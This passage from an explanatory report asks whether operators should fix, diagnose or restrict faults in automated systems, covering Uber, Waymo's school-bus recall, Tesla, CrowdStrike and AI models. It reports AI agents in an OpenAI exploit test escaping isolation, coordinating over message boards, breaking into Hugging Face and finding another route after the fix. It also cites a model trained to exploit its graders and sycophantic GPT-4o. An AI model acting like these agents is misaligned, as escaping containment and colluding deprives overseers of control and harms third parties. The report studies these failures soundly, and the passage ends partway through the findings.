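| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard to soften a crash | Yes | Uber removed both limits |
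| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Partly | Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system has priority |
| The operator was not watching the road | No | Uber installed cameras that sound an alert |
| Only one employee was in the car | No | Uber went back to two |
| Uber had no safety division | No | Uber created one |
| Arizona required no application | No | Nothing by November 2019 |
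| A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath | No | The city replaced it with rocks |

The problems in the top two rows were strong candidates for a fleet-wide fix, since all of Uber's Volvos of this model ran the same system. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This suggests that a software change alone would have saved her life, though Uber ran the test itself, on an event its engineers had studied closely.

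Critics of looking for a single root cause can accept this and still object that the software would have kept making other mistakes. The NTSB expected an experimental system to have errors, and concluded that how dangerous those errors are depends on the other layers of protection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and the operator misses a tenth of them, leaving 10 uncaught. A software fix that prevents 20 of the 100 mistakes would reduce the uncaught ones to 8. A separate emergency braking system that catches four-fifths of the mistakes the operator misses would reduce them from 10 to 2, without anyone having to know what the mistakes are. The gain would be smaller if the conditions that confuse the software, such as darkness, also defeated the braking system.

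### Replies to the systems view

Official investigators can answer that they already look beyond a single cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, but it also listed contributing factors. These included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with their growing inattention, all of which the NTSB attributed to the company's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

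This is a good reply to the claim that investigators name only one cause, but the order in which the NTSB listed the causes still matters. It put the operator first, although it judged in the same report that Uber's organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit. Other writers have put different causes first. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, led with the software when the NTSB published its early findings. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a legal study, wrongly reports that the NTSB considered Uber's safety culture the most likely cause.

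A more practical objection is that engineers need something they can change this week. A programmer cannot work out which line to edit from Cook's statement that "safety is a characteristic of systems". Uber expected its new safety management system, a formal set of procedures for controlling risk, to take four to five years.

However, the quickest remedy is sometimes outside the software. Uber could have put a second employee back in each car within days, and its supervisors could have started watching the videos they already had. Governments are much slower to make changes, and Arizona had still not acted 20 months after the crash.

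Critics of root causes have the most trouble answering the objection that a long list of causes can excuse everyone. If the operator, the managers, the state and a brick pattern all contributed, each party can blame the others. *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the Tempe crash to model who is responsible for what in systems that use AI, notes that prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable in 2019 and that the company settled with Herzberg's family. Nothing suggests that a list of causes led to either outcome, but a company could use such a list to avoid responsibility.

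The usual defence is that preventing accidents and assigning blame are separate tasks. The NTSB, for example, does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But an operator that only wants to prevent accidents still has to decide what to change first, and CAST identifies many possible changes without a formula for ranking them. Investigators could rank them by how many future incidents each would prevent, as in the example of the 100 mistakes, though they would often have to guess the numbers.

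### Fixing or diagnosing too small a part of the system

If the critics are right, fixing the software now and diagnosing it first can both address too small a part of the system. Uber could have updated its software the next morning or spent months finding out exactly why the software's classifications kept changing. Either way, if it had changed nothing else, its cars would have returned to the road with one poorly supervised operator each and without Volvo's emergency braking.

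A driverless fleet still depends on people and procedures outside the car. Remote assistants answer questions, staff enter road closures, and committees decide when to restrict service. A software update may not fix a fault in any of these, such as the remote-assistance error at Waymo in January 2026.

An operator can act on this and still look for root causes. While engineers work on the software, other staff can ask what else should have prevented the incident, and why it did not. This broader kind of remedy can still fail. Waymo's June 2026 remedy for freeway construction zones went beyond software, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

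## Whether a fleet-wide fix ends the behaviour

The case for changing a whole fleet's software at once depends on the change usually stopping the behaviour. Advocates of diagnosis and of restriction doubt that it does, and road data can partly settle the question. The best-documented test is Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so outsiders could count incidents before and after the fix without relying on the company.

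### The fault that Waymo found

Waymo wrote in its recall report that its feature for keeping cars from blocking buses caused the behaviour only after the driverless software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

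The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had folded back its stop arm. The company's own monitoring picked this up. (The Atlanta event that led to the federal investigation happened on the same day. It may be the same event, although NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car stopped at first.)

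Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. The company decided on the hotfix on 30 October, 38 days after the first event, and installed it from 5 to 17 November. The update was meant to stop cars from prioritising clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights.

A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

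Before Waymo acted, its engineers had identified the release that brought out the behaviour and explained how an old feature and a new one combined to produce it. The case is therefore a test of both diagnosing the cause first and fixing the whole fleet quickly.

### Incidents that the diagnosis does not explain

The August software release cannot have caused all the incidents, because some happened before it. Atlanta's public schools reported six between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* Either the older software already had some weakness around school buses, or the earliest incidents had a separate cause.

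Other incidents differed from the one Waymo described. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then moved off too soon. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes Austin videos in which some cars didn't stop at all and others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted beside the bus and then passed the second.

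Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. Many of the cars did not visibly slow down, he writes, and those that stopped and went on were generally not repositioning themselves to clear the bus's path. He also says the cars had no reason to move, because a bus with its door open is not about to drive off. This last point is weaker than the others, because Waymo's explanation was that the software wrongly treated the cars as blocking the bus. However, that explanation assumes the cars first stopped to yield, so it cannot account for any that never slowed down.

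Waymo's figures also don't account for every recorded incident. The company linked the fault to 12 citations (notices of fines that the police mail to the vehicle's owner), all from 25 September to 14 November. By 14 November, Austin had recorded 19 incidents and Atlanta six, so as many as 13 of the 25 may have had another cause. Some of those notices may also have reached Waymo too late for its count.

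A change in the car's priorities might not have helped even in the Atlanta incident that started the investigation. Waymo told the Austin station KXAN, whose report NewsNation carried, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the car had too little information about the bus.

### Incidents after the update

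On 5 November Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had updated its software to address the problem. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter. Austin ISD's lawyers concluded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

The five incidents support only the second half of that complaint. Installation began on the day of Waymo's letter and took 12 days, and the latest incident happened on 14 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Investigators need to know which software version each car was running to tell whether the fix failed or had not yet been installed. NHTSA asked Waymo for that information in December.

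Later incidents do not have this explanation, because every affected car had the update by then.

| Date | What happened | Does the recall's diagnosis explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| From May 2025 | Cars passed buses in Atlanta | Not those before the August release |
| 5–14 November | Five cars passed buses in Austin | Possibly, if they still had the old software |
| 1 December | A car passed a bus that had shown its signals for nearly a minute | Only if the fix was incomplete |
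| 19 December | A car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it | Only if the fix was incomplete |
| 12 January 2026 | A car stopped, asked a remote assistant about the bus and drove on after the reply | No |
| 25 March | A car passed a bus as children were boarding | Unknown |

The school district's police chief gave the account of 1 December in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The account of 19 December comes from The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* adds the dates 11 and 13 December. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) is the source for the March event.

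In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours and later described the session as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Engineers who thought the cars' priorities were the whole problem would have had little use for such data, so Waymo was probably also checking whether its cars could reliably recognise a bus's signals, a possible fault that the recall report does not mention.

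Meanwhile, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo declined, and told KXAN that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Any of these restrictions would have protected children while engineers worked out why the incidents continued.

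### The car that asked and got the wrong answer

The clearest example of an incident that better driving software might not have prevented happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

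Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles, five of them with human drivers.

The software at first responded correctly by stopping the car and waiting for advice. Retraining it on more pictures of school buses might have removed the need to ask the agent, but would not have explained the agent's answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the signals, too little time or unclear instructions. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

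Some remedies are outside the agent's control. Waymo could require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves, regardless of the agent's reply. The second remedy is a software change, but engineers would think of it only after learning about the conversation. The footage from the bus alone would show a Waymo stopping and then driving on too soon, exactly as in the recall.

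### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the agency's filing by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, according to the same account. The agency has not made the total public.

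NHTSA's query aims to assess the remedy and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times reported that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

NHTSA's finding means that the update did not completely fix the behaviour, but it may still have reduced it. The fault was in service for about two months before the update, and the period after it lasted almost a year. If a fleet had 20 incidents in the 10 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. People also looked harder for incidents once they knew about the problem, which would have increased the later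 count.

Waymo's reply is also compatible with the finding, because the post-remedy incidents could all have happened by March, or some could have happened since without a citation. Waymo's first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

### How long a fleet must run without an incident

Even if a fix works perfectly, the operator cannot know this straight away, because incidents were rare before the fix as well. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none over an exposure E is

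*e*^(−λE).

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none over exposure E is e^(−λE), where exposure can be measured in weeks, miles or encounters with school buses. This probability falls to 5 per cent when λE is about 3, so after a clean record over exposure E, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/E. If the true rate were higher, a record this long with no incidents would occur less than one time in 20.

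Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. To show that a fix has cut this rate by 90 per cent, the operator has to bring the upper bound on the rate down to 0.17 a week. That takes about 18 weeks without a citation (3 ÷ 0.17). If there is one citation in that time, the upper bound becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of weeks, and the operator needs 28 weeks in total.

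| Reduction to demonstrate | Weeks needed with no citation | Weeks needed with one citation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 17.5 | 28 |
| 99% | 175 | 277 |

The last row is not achievable in practice. Children are in school for about 36 weeks a year, so 175 weeks would take nearly five school years. Waymo would replace the software many times in that period.

These figures also depend on the old rate, which is uncertain. Twelve citations in seven weeks could have come from a true rate as low as about one a week, and the 90 per cent test would then require about 30 weeks without a citation.

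On 5 December 2025, 18 days after the update was complete, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. According to the table, 18 days without a citation would have been too short to show even a 50 per cent reduction in the rate. Those 18 days were not free of citations either. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year as of 1 December.

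Waymo may have had better evidence than citations. Its cars presumably meet school buses far more often than they receive citations, but those extra encounters do not shorten the wait if the operator still counts only citations. At a hypothetical 3,000 encounters a week, the old rate would be one citation per 1,750 encounters, and the 90 per cent test would need 52,500 encounters without a citation, which again takes 17.5 weeks.

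The operator can shorten the test by counting an event more common than citations. Waymo's logs could show every car that moved at all before a stop arm folded back, whether or not a camera caught it. If that happened ten times as often as a citation, the 90 per cent test would take less than two weeks. But the operator would have to show that the small movements have the same cause as the dangerous ones. The logs may also omit cases in which a car failed to recognise the bus.

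### School holidays, fleet growth and cameras

The rule requires equal exposure, which calendar weeks measure poorly. A fix installed in June would appear to work all summer because no school buses were running. Waymo completed its update on 17 November, shortly before Thanksgiving and the winter break, when school buses also stop running.

Exposure to stopped school buses can also change during the school term. If a district merged several bus stops into one, cars would encounter fewer stopped buses, and citations could fall even if the software had not improved.

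Fleet growth shortens the time needed to show that a fix has worked. Waymo's November 2025 update covered 3,067 vehicles, and by June 2026 NHTSA listed 3,871 with the same generation of the driving system. With 26 per cent more cars and the same number of school bus encounters per car, 14 weeks without a violation would provide as much evidence as 18 did before. But cars that Waymo adds in a city with few school buses, or runs mostly at night, would add almost no evidence.

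The number of recorded incidents depends on detection as much as exposure. Austin ISD found the violations by reviewing its own video after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo. A district without cameras might therefore have recorded no incidents, however local robotaxis behaved.

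### What the Austin counts show

The Austin counts allow a rough estimate of the November update's effect. Austin ISD recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, or 1.5 a week. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column, gives a total of 25 by about 10 February, so six occurred after the update. If holidays took up three weeks, the old rate would have produced about 14 violations in the roughly nine weeks of school that remained.

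So the rate apparently fell by a little more than half. This is moderate evidence that the update helped, because if it had changed nothing, chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in 20. But it is strong evidence against a 90 per cent reduction, which would leave six or more incidents only about one time in 200. (Both calculations assume that Waymo's cars met as many Austin school buses per school week after the update as before it.)

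The record since March is better. Austin had roughly nine school weeks between the 25 March incident and the summer holiday. The next school year was about to start on 17 August (Aldis, 2026, *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*), which adds about 12 weeks before NHTSA's announcement on 9 November. If Waymo's statement is right, these 21 weeks without a citation are enough to show a reduction of about 90 per cent from the autumn 2025 rate.

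The November 2025 hotfix does not deserve all the credit for this. According to the column, Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks after the parking-lot test and has probably changed the relevant parts several times since. It may also have changed its instructions to remote assistants after the January incident. The hotfix seems to have removed one cause of the behaviour, while others took months longer to remove.

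Waymo's comparison with human drivers is difficult to check. The column counts about 8,000 violations by all drivers in Austin, or one for every 263 vehicles, and 25 by a Waymo fleet of just over 100. By that measure, a Waymo was 65 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to pass a stopped bus. But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's 2025 figures of two million miles a week for about 2,000 vehicles work out to 1,000 miles a week per car, about five times the weekly average of someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

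Adjusting for distance reduces the ratio to about 12. Using Koopman's estimate of 200 Waymo cars in Austin halves it to about six. These figures cover the months before and after the update, and nobody has published how many buses each group encountered. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers.

The Austin police also say that about 98 per cent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one company answers for the driving of a whole fleet. But it does test the main advantage expected of shared software, that every car should improve after one car's mistake.

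### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA has questioned remedies from Tesla as well as Waymo. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's update added more prominent warnings and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after cars that already had the update crashed and the agency ran preliminary tests. In a letter the following month, it counted 20 such crashes and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The query was apparently still open at the end of 2025.

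Tesla's fix had to change how drivers behave, and they may get used to a new warning or find a way round it. Verifying the fix is also harder than in the school-bus case, because a drop in crashes could mean that drivers are using Autopilot more safely or that they are using it less. NHTSA therefore has to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on, and whether the update caused them to use it less.

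### Fast updates that caused new faults

A fix can also end one behaviour and start another. In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, to owners in a test programme. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's recall report, communication between two of the car's chips could break down when the car woke from standby. The software then miscalculated the speed of other vehicles.

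Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it and returned others to the previous version. It began sending out a corrected version on 25 October, two days after the original release. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The fault was serious because a car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. But it appeared often enough for owners to notice overnight, and only cars in the test programme had the software.

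CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 did far more damage. CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon software looks for attacks on its customers' computers. That morning it sent Windows machines a small file of new detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, the whole computer crashed.

The company's checking tool also had a fault and passed the file. Earlier rules of this kind had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had never mattered. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

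CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once so that the rules could keep up with attackers. That is reasonable when the rules stop an attack already under way, because waiting would leave every machine exposed. CrowdStrike did the same with routine updates, and began releasing the rules in stages after the July 2024 outage.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

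A staged release might go to 1 per cent of the fleet, then 10 per cent, then all of it, with a pause after each step. *Automatic rollback* adds a monitor that checks each updated unit against set limits, such as a number of crashes or hard stops per hour, and restores the earlier version if the unit exceeds them. Both methods can limit a fault's effects before the operator understands the fault.

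Staged release and automatic rollback both work well against faults that show up quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of its customers' machines, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes, and the other 99 per cent could have kept running. Automatic rollback would have helped only if it didn't depend on the program that crashed. Many machines failed every time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A safer design keeps the old version on the machine and uses a separate, simpler program to switch back to it after a failed start.

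A short trial on part of a fleet is likely to miss a rare fault. Suppose an operator installs a release on a tenth of its fleet for a week, and the release contains a fault as common as Waymo's school-bus fault, which led to 1.7 citations a week across the whole fleet. The operator should expect 0.17 citations during the trial. The chance of seeing none is about 84 per cent, so the release would normally pass. The trial would have to last about 18 weeks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

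Something similar happened with the release that exposed the fault. The version dated 20 August 2025 did not reach most of Waymo's fleet until mid-September, when schools in Austin had been open for almost a month. The first event Waymo attributes to the release came on 22 September, after the broad deployment. Any checks the company ran on the early cars did not stop the release.

A monitor that triggers automatic rollback would probably also have missed Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped bus does not crash, brake hard or request help, so its trip looks normal by the usual measures. Waymo could have set a limit on the number of stop arms its cars passed, but the count would have depended on the cars recognising the stop arms. Rollback also needs a safe version to return to. Airbus had one for the A320, but Waymo's freeway fault went back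 years.

An operator can test software for rare faults without putting more cars at risk by replaying old encounters. At the invented figure of 3,000 school-bus encounters a week, three months of logs would contain about 39,000. Engineers can run the new release and the one already in service on these encounters and examine every case in which the new one moves off earlier. This test might have caught the August fault, because the older version would have stayed where it was, but it would not have caught the wrong answer from Michigan, because logs of earlier encounters cannot show how a person will answer the next question.

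## Whether the cause can be found when the behaviour was learned

Looking for the cause before acting only makes sense if engineers can find it. Waymo's engineers could explain much of the school-bus behaviour, but behaviour that comes from training is much harder to explain, whether in a language model or in the part of a car's software that recognises objects. Supporters of a quick fix or a restriction can then argue against waiting for a diagnosis, because engineers may never reach one.

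### Why tracing the code fails

An ordinary program contains conditions, such as "if the impact was from the side, pull over", so engineers can replay an event line by line and find the condition that caused the error. A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic on every input, multiplying numbers by its parameters, adding up the results and passing them to the next layer. Engineers can record every step exactly and still not know why the output was wrong, because billions of parameters contribute to it and no single one stands for "school bus" or "permission to delete".

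The word "cause" also becomes ambiguous. In an invented example, a user asks an AI agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes the folder. Investigators could blame any of these:

| Kind of cause | What it might be here |
|---|---|
| A training example | Conversations in which "tidy up" meant deleting everything |
| A reward | Training that scored agents on how few files remained |
| An input | A folder name that began with "temp" |
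| An internal representation | A pattern of activity inside the network that marks things as disposable |
| The instructions and tools around the model | A delete command that asks for no confirmation |

All five causes can apply to the same deletion, and removing any one of them might have saved the folder. The fixes differ in how many other folders they would save. Renaming this folder helps no other user, while adding a confirmation step protects every user but doesn't change what the agent learned.

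### Rerunning the event and changing one thing

Engineers usually start by running the same situation again. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same request might fail in only one run out of ten. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the failure happens.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 10 of 100 reruns. The engineers rename the folder, run the task another 100 times and count five deletions. Even if the name had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in five, so the drop is weak evidence that the name accounted for half of the problem. To tell a 10 per cent rate from a 5 per cent rate reliably, they need about 435 runs of each version, which takes a lot of computing if each run lasts several days but little if the task is short.

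The same method works on a car's perception system. Engineers can edit the flashing lights out of recorded images of a school bus, and if the car's response doesn't change, the lights were not affecting it. Engineers can learn this way which inputs matter, but not how the network came to depend on them. They also test only the inputs they think to change.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. By comparing checkpoints, engineers can often work out when the model learned a behaviour more precisely than they could by comparing releases. But a lot happens in training between two checkpoints. To find out which part mattered, engineers would have to train the model again with one part left out, and few companies will pay to do that more than occasionally for a large model.

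### Looking inside the model and its training

*Training-data attribution* estimates, without retraining the model, how its output would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied one such method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many examples, which makes it less likely that deleting a single example would remove a behaviour. The estimates are also approximate, and they suit training on fixed texts better than *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task itself and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

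*Interpretability* researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. They can then suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour stops, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. The main limit is that these methods explain only some cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

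Researchers have run at least one fair test of whether investigators can find a learned cause. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The exercise was easier than a real inquiry in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find.

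Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. This is the easiest evidence to read, but it can leave out what drove the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in test questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. So although a written plan to cheat is good evidence of cheating, the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model did not cheat.

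When a task is long, investigators must also find the step at which things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The best method for each task correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. On *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 agent logs in which people had marked the errors, the best model scored 11 per cent at finding and classifying them. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better, but operators should still have people check an automated diagnosis before acting on it.

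### Three server faults that looked like a worse model

Sometimes the learned behaviour is not at fault at all. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers, and many of them naturally suspected the model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run it:

| Fault | Introduced | What users could see | First correction |
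|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which turns programs into chip instructions | 25–26 August | Occasional loss of the most probable word | 4 September |

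The first fault affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The symptoms differed by platform, and some users saw no change. Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

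The compiler bug supports the warning that a quick fix can hide a deeper fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes went missing and added a workaround. They later fixed what they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround in August. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which then reached users. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether the debugging tools were switched on.

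Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it might have affected, but rolled back the change there anyway. This was sensible, because proving that the bug affected the model would have taken longer than reversing the change.

A similar episode in 2026 was easier to narrow down because Anthropic could quickly confirm that its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the same models, was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the model. Retraining Claude would not have fixed the problem in either episode, so an operator should check the servers and software around a model before changing the model itself.

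### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

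Afterwards, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". In a longer analysis on 2 May, it described how several reward signals, each scoring answers on a different quality, shape a model during reinforcement learning. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

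This diagnosis is plausible, and it fits Cook's account of causes that are harmless separately. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have settled the question. As with the A320, the rollback did not require knowing whether the diagnosis was right.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. The trial missed the fault because it measured users' approval, which the faulty model tended to seek, and not because the fault was rare. A trial that measures roughly the same thing as the reward will often pass faults that the reward creates. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the quantitative results.

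### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest published diagnosis of learned behaviour concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they communicated through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

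OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model and 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. We can't tell from this split which model was more prone to the behaviour without also knowing how many copies of each were running.

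#### A fix that removed the route

OpenAI had seen much of this behaviour before. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June responders linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals.

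The agents' activity overloaded the shared service on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, started a rebuilt version that fixed the known weakness. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July and had built a new message board by that evening.

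This was a fast and competent repair of a security flaw, but it treated the flaw as the cause of the behaviour. The agents had learned to look for ways round an obstacle. The flaw was only one of those ways, and they found another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board at the time. If they had, they might have kept the tests closed until they knew why the agents were using it.

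#### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The company then stopped more and more of its work:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | The ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and at first all outbound network access from the research environment |
| 23 July | All reported work with the research model's family, whose parameters it locked away |
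| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more copy from the same family, which it had missed |
| August | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for release, for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the August pauses. The copy found on 29 July illustrates why AI developers, like the airlines with the A320, need to know which version is running where.

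Locking the model away protected everyone else but made diagnosis harder. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could, for example, remove one message and rerun an agent's decision to join the attack. The investigators had to work from what the agents had left behind.

#### What the investigations found

OpenAI described the incident as an outlier that needed three conditions: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their task.

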